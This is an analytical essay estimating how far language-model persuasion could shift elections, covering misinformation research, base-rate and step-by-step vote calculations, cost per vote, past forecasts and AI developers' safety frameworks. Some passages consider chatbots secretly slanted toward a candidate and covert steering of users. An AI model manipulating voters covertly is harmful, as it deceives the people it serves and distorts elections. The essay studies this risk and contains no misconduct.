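Part of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Binder's deals would count as persuasion, and the senators in the example were better off. Someone who cares about concentrated power will still see a serious problem with the deals, though someone who cares mainly about honest dealing may see none.

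### Whether the earlier measurements were too narrow

Some psychologists think researchers have underestimated the harm from misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive). If these psychologists are right, the earlier record would be a poor guide even to the effects of the older tools.

Budak and colleagues defend the low estimates. Russian troll posts had a large potential audience on Facebook, but they made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Known untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and the 20% of Americans with the most conservative news habits made 62% of those visits. When researchers also counted television and other media, fake news sites made up only about 0.1% of what people consumed.

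*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) replies that misinformation is common enough to matter under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that narrow definitions leave out newspapers that mislead readers by selecting true facts, and false stories that can reach people through journalists who never mention the source.

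| Question | Budak and colleagues | Ecker, Tay and colleagues | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much misinformation do people see? | Little, and mostly a committed minority | More, if misleading but accurate stories count | Mainly the definition |
| Does it change behaviour? | There is little good evidence of large effects | Yes, including decisions about vaccines | Facts |
| Does it reduce trust or distort the news? | Possibly | Probably, so studies of direct effects miss some of the harm | Facts |
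| Does it matter if it only strengthens existing views? | Yes, especially if it leads to violence | Yes, if it could harm the person or the public | Very little |

The two sides are closer on the first question than they seem. In an article published by the Pulitzer Center, Jon Roozenbeek, who worked with Ecker, agrees that fabricated news is rare. Brendan Nyhan, who worked with Budak, objects in the same article to putting everything under the term "misinformation". More data on fabricated stories would not settle the disagreement over what that term should cover.

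Tay and colleagues argue that some people would behave differently if all misinformation disappeared, so it must be a cause of their behaviour as well as a symptom of wider problems. This shows that the effect isn't zero, but Budak and colleagues don't claim that it is. The argument doesn't show that the effect is large.

Tay and colleagues also cite a natural experiment that used the position of cable channels to show that watching Fox News reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence is good, but it concerns a television channel that millions chose to watch. It supports a wider range of forecasts for chatbots that people consult and trust, but does little to show that researchers underestimated bots or deepfakes.

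Slow accumulation is harder to rule out, since most studies last only days or weeks. Simon and Altay point to Acronym's adverts, which had little effect after eight months, but Fox News had four years to influence its viewers. Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. If a source moves opinion by 0.1 points every month, and a third of the accumulated effect survives to the next month, the total never exceeds 0.15 points. If nine tenths survives, the total approaches 1 point. In several survey experiments, roughly a third of the effect of a single chatbot conversation remained after a month, but a source that people use every day may have a more lasting effect.

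In CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation*, Ecker and two colleagues argue that small changes in behaviour can matter when many people are affected. A small shift could decide a close election, but so could many other things, such as the weather. People who agree on the measured size of a shift can still disagree about whether half a point is tolerable, because that is a judgement about elections.

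Both groups want more research outside rich Western countries. Budak and colleagues report that only 13% of the hours Facebook spent checking for false or misleading content in 2020 went to content outside the United States. They expect people elsewhere to see more of it.

### Warnings that led to defences

A warning may have been right even if little harm followed, because people may have acted on it. Budak and colleagues accept that the problems may have been worse before the platforms made changes, Facebook after the 2016 election and YouTube in 2019. If those changes worked, later studies measured the effect of misinformation on platforms that were already limiting it.

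The robocall that imitated Joe Biden may be an example of deterrence. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, making the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, although a jury later acquitted him. Nobody repeated the trick during that election, perhaps because the fine frightened potential imitators or because they saw no sign that the call had worked. The fears that creators described to Daepp and colleagues are better evidence of deterrence, but interviews alone can't show how much those fears mattered, because people may prefer to give respectable reasons for avoiding deception.

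Some defences achieve little. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Budak and colleagues cite a study that found no discernible effect on how much fringe content Parler's users consumed overall, because the users moved to similar sites.

To measure what defences prevent, researchers could compare similar countries or platforms before and after only some of them introduced a rule. They would need to measure how many people saw deceptive material, not just how much was reported, because a rule can also change reporting. They could learn just as much from the removal of a defence. If exposure rose where a platform stopped checking posts but stayed level where checks continued, the checks had probably worked. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms are shutting down measures that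 work, so such comparisons may now be possible. However, it also reports that platforms are sharing less data with researchers, who may be unable to measure the effect.

Warnings can also cause some of the harm they describe. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65% of the news they saw on social media was misinformation, far more than any of the measurements suggest. People who believe that may stop trusting accurate news as well. A forecaster who credits warnings with preventing harm should also account for this possible loss of trust.

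## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate how much language models will affect elections by counting how often similar tools had large effects, or by estimating each step between a message and a vote. With either method, changing a few assumptions changes the answer a great deal.

### Counting past cases

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a count of past cases into a probability for the next one:

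probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that we consider every underlying success rate equally likely before seeing any cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three failures in a row don't imply that success is impossible.

Suppose "success" means a large effect on how people voted or behaved. Nobody has shown such an effect for psychographic targeting, bots or deepfakes, so the rule gives language models a chance of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. Adding three broadcasters with large estimated effects (Russia's NTV, German radio under the Nazis and Rwanda's RTLM) raises the chance to (3 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 50%.

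Neither figure is very reliable, because with so few real cases, the imaginary ones strongly affect the result. Even if the rule's assumptions held, three failures would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 60%.

The rule also treats each case as a separate test, but the cases are related. Researchers studied the three feared tools mostly in a few rich democracies, where the same obstacles, such as party loyalty, limited the effects of all three. It may be more accurate to count them as one case than as three.

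People may also have chosen the cases after learning the results. This is a problem for the three tools as well as the broadcasters, since the tools are famous partly because the fears about them look exaggerated in hindsight. The definition of "large" is also flexible, and a forecaster could count Fox News's gain of about half a point for the Republicans as large or not. Counting deepfakes as a failure is another assumption, because nobody has measured their effect on votes.

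| Cases counted | Large effects | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| The three feared tools, treated as one case | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| The three feared tools | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| The same, plus phone calls, mail and television adverts in US general elections | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| The three feared tools and three broadcasters | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| The three broadcasters | 3 of 3 | 80% |

A forecaster can use both groups by estimating how likely language models are to resemble each one. Someone who sees a 25% chance that chatbots will work like the broadcasters, and a 75% chance that they will work like the feared tools, would get 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%. This figure has all the flaws of the 80% and the 20%. But the calculation turns a vague disagreement about reference classes into a disagreement about the 25%, which evidence on how people use and trust chatbots could help settle.

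### From a text message to a vote

Estimating each step uses more of the evidence. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts one million people, all of whom will vote. One campaign in 2026 got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Assume that the conversations raise support for the candidate by 10 percentage points among those who reply, and that half of this gain lasts until election day:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 850 votes

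That is 0.085 percentage points of the million votes, or 0.17 points of the margin if all 850 people switched from the main opponent.

The 10-point assumption is generous for a race between well-known candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots moved people's ratings by only a few points on a 100-point scale, and a change in ratings doesn't necessarily change anyone's vote. Assuming that half the effect lasts is also generous if the conversation happens a month or more before the vote. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out people who repeat the chatbot's arguments to their friends.

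The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | Votes gained | High value | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 450 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Shift among those who reply | 3 points | 255 | 20 points | 1,700 |
| Share of the shift that lasts | One third | 567 | All of it | 1,700 |

The low reply rate comes from the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The 20% rate represents a future in which a fifth of voters discuss the election with a persuasive chatbot, and no campaign is known to have come near it.

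Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, but the share of people who reply could grow by far the most. It could rise almost 60-fold before reaching 100%, while the share of the effect that lasts could only double.

Even a perfectly persuasive chatbot would win few votes if few people replied to it. Suppose half of the 17,000 people who reply already support the candidate, and the chatbot permanently wins over all the others. The campaign would gain 8,500 votes, or 0.85 percentage points. A campaign that relies on texts would therefore benefit more from a model that got many more people to reply than from a more persuasive one.

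### From survey experiments to ordinary use

The lab-to-field ratio combines several of these steps into one number. It was about 0.09 (0.034 / 0.36) in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, but the confidence interval for the hidden arguments is consistent with ratios from zero to about 0.19, and the hypothetical ballot gives about 0.05.

The ratio already allows for users who never saw the arguments, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't also multiply by the share of users reached. It doesn't allow for voters who use a different assistant or none. Suppose a quarter of voters use an assistant whose owner secretly favours a candidate, and that an open conversation would move their votes by 10 points. The estimated gain is:

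0.25 × 10 × 0.09 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

With the highest ratio, 0.19, the gain is about 0.5 points. Both figures are probably too high because they assume that the ratio for basic income also applies to candidates. The researchers also estimate that without the economic news and suggested topics they added, the assistant would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

Other methods of persuasion have different ratios. In the texting example, a 10-point effect among people who reply becomes 0.085 points among everyone texted, a ratio below 0.01. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain if people saw the message as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

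A similar gap appears in research on nudges, small changes to how people are offered a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in the units' trials.

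DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that difference to selective publication. Small trials produce some large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those. Without selective publication, the journals' average would have been about 3.6 points, and the nudge units' average would have been about two fifths of that. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudges tested.

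The figures of one sixth and one tenth have different causes, so they don't measure the same thing. Selective publication can't explain the gap in the chatbot experiment, because both effects come from the same preregistered study. The nudge research is a reason to be cautious about small published studies, and that caution applies more to early work on tailored messages than to recent chatbot experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

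### What a vote costs

Another way to compare chatbots with existing methods is by the cost per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues calculated this by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, with unpaid users from Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
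| Chatbot, with Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

According to Simon, the published version of the paper puts the top of the chatbot range at $75. "Vote" here means a person newly persuaded to support a policy, because the experiments did not measure votes for candidates.

The chatbot's advantage in the cost estimates comes entirely from assumptions about how persuasive each method would be outside the survey. In the survey experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher was about as persuasive as the chatbot, and both effects fell to about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers assumed that outside the survey a video advert would keep only 1% of the video's effect, the lowest figure any of the experts gave, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

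Chen and colleagues chose 1% because campaigns usually have little effect and experts tend to be overconfident. But with the experts' median of 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. And if real conversations were half as effective as those in the survey, the chatbot would cost $96 to $148 per vote, about the same as or more than the advert under the 1% assumption. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did.

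The estimates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. If newer models are twice as persuasive, the cost per vote halves, to between $24 and $37. But the number of people willing to listen still limits the total effect. Chen and colleagues calculate that talking to all of the roughly 110,000 American users of their survey platform would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 points among the people who saw it. This is about half the texting estimate, and both are small because only about one person in a hundred starts a conversation.

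### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few forecasts of AI persuasion are specific enough to score. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) comes close, narrating each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In his version of 2024, Russia uses language models to produce much more propaganda, and political campaigns train models on polling data to write whatever pushes readers towards an opinion. Chatbots also nudge their users towards approved views. By 2026, the internet has split into a few territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

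In an interview for Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said of his propaganda forecast, "I basically missed this." He thought AI propaganda had appeared, but less than he had feared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also counts the forecast among his few errors.

He did much better on the technology. He expected a contest between the United States and China over chips, models that give better answers by working on them longer, and useful AI assistants by 2026. The persuasion technique he described was also feasible, since researchers have trained a model to pick the replies most likely to change someone's mind. He misjudged how widely people would use such methods and how much difference they would make. He was closer on regulation, expecting a patchwork of poorly enforced rules, which fairly describes American state laws on AI-made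 political adverts.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he was still very uncertain, and that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. That is possible for bots, whose operators don't publish their results, but it is not a good defence of the whole forecast, because people would have noticed if the internet had split into separate political territories.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), was milder. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly while defences also improved, with some but not massive damage to public reasoning. So far this looks more accurate about the damage but less accurate about the speed, because language models went from matching ordinary people to beating expert persuaders within a few years.

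In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Tadepalli reproduces the post). His claim about ability has held up well for typed conversations, in which models beat champion debaters in 2026, apparently by writing more and faster. Nobody has shown a similar advantage in face-to-face persuasion or long relationships. Altman didn't describe the strange outcomes he had in mind, so that part of his forecast can't be scored.

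These forecasts suggest a common error: assuming that a persuasive model will soon have a large effect on the public. Three forecasts from two people are far too few to show how often forecasters make this error.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Broockman and three co-authors titled *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. But an earlier version of the nudge research, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), found that nudge practitioners predicted the nudge units' effects almost perfectly, while most forecasters overestimated them.

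The two groups had different tasks, and picking the best message is harder than predicting an average effect. Feedback may matter as well, because nudge units see the results of their own trials, while campaigns rarely learn whose vote they changed. People who predict the effects of AI persuasion mostly lack such feedback too, which is a reason to use wide ranges.

### What AI developers decided

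AI companies have also had to judge the risk, because their safety policies list the dangerous abilities they test for. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. By April 2025 its recent models had reached a "medium" level of persuasion risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI based the medium rating for one of these models, o1, mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, rather than on whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

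OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement does not specify which condition persuasion fails. A gradual change in public opinion might fail the last one, because people can change their minds again, but an election result is much harder to reverse. OpenAI said it would instead manage the risk through rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

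OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which it defines to include election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three levels of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three risks but has set none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring people's use of a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

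OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but the plans it describes there concern security, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

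The company tests for this in experiments with people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomly assigning participants to explicit steering by a model, less explicit steering, or a comparison without AI, and then measuring their attitudes and behaviour. The April update of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the critical level for manipulation. It also adds lower "tracked" levels to give earlier warning of some other risks, but not of manipulation.

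These decisions, like campaigns' spending on targeted adverts, are weak evidence about the size of the risk. But the companies' methods measure different parts of the problem. Google DeepMind's experiments can show how much a conversation changes participants. OpenAI's monitoring can show how many people try to use its models for persuasion and, with public data, how far their material spreads.

Judging by the numbers, spread deserves more attention in elections because uptake limits the result so strongly. That argument doesn't apply to attempts to manipulate a single official or employee, because monitoring might detect the attempt only after it had succeeded.

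### What should change the forecast

The most useful new evidence would be a field experiment by a campaign, but comparing one million voters it texted with one million it left alone could easily miss the 0.085-point gain in the texting example. The margin of error on the difference in support would be about 0.14 percentage points, even if everyone revealed how they had voted.

A better design would randomise only the 17,000 people who reply, assigning half to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that only explains how to vote. Even if just one in ten answered a later survey, the margin of error would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a 10-point shift. The campaign could then multiply the result by the reply rate. Kalla and Broockman used similar reasoning when they compared only voters who had opened the door to a canvasser. The forecast should rise if the shift on election day,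 in a race between the two main parties, is 10 points or more, and fall if it is only 1 or 2 points.

Reply rates can be studied more simply. If several campaigns reported that 10% or more of the voters they texted had a real conversation, the estimate for texting would rise about sixfold. It would fall if voters replied less often as they got used to the texts. For chatbots that people consult on their own, the best sign would be a large increase in requests for voting advice, which made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. If that share reached 1% before the 2028 presidential election, companies' control over the answers would matter much more.

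A company's power to influence its users also depends on whether they accept it. Velez and colleagues generated replies to some of their users' messages with an instruction to persuade openly, and scored them with software that predicts which replies people prefer. These replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than replies that hid the persuasion. That suggests users would like an assistant less if the company made it push harder, but predicted preferences are weaker evidence than users' behavior. The forecast should rise if people keep using an assistant that they know is slanted, or if a longer experiment with a model trained to persuade finds a lab-to-field ratio well above one fifth. It should fall if a similar experiment on a real election finds a ratio near zero with a narrow interval.

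If auditors caught a popular chatbot secretly favouring a candidate, that would raise the probability that companies will try to influence elections, but it would not show that they can succeed. Other news should change the forecast even less. A survey experiment in which a newer model beats the previous record would be weak evidence about uptake, and a surprising election result or higher spending on AI-made adverts would be weak evidence about whether AI changed any votes.
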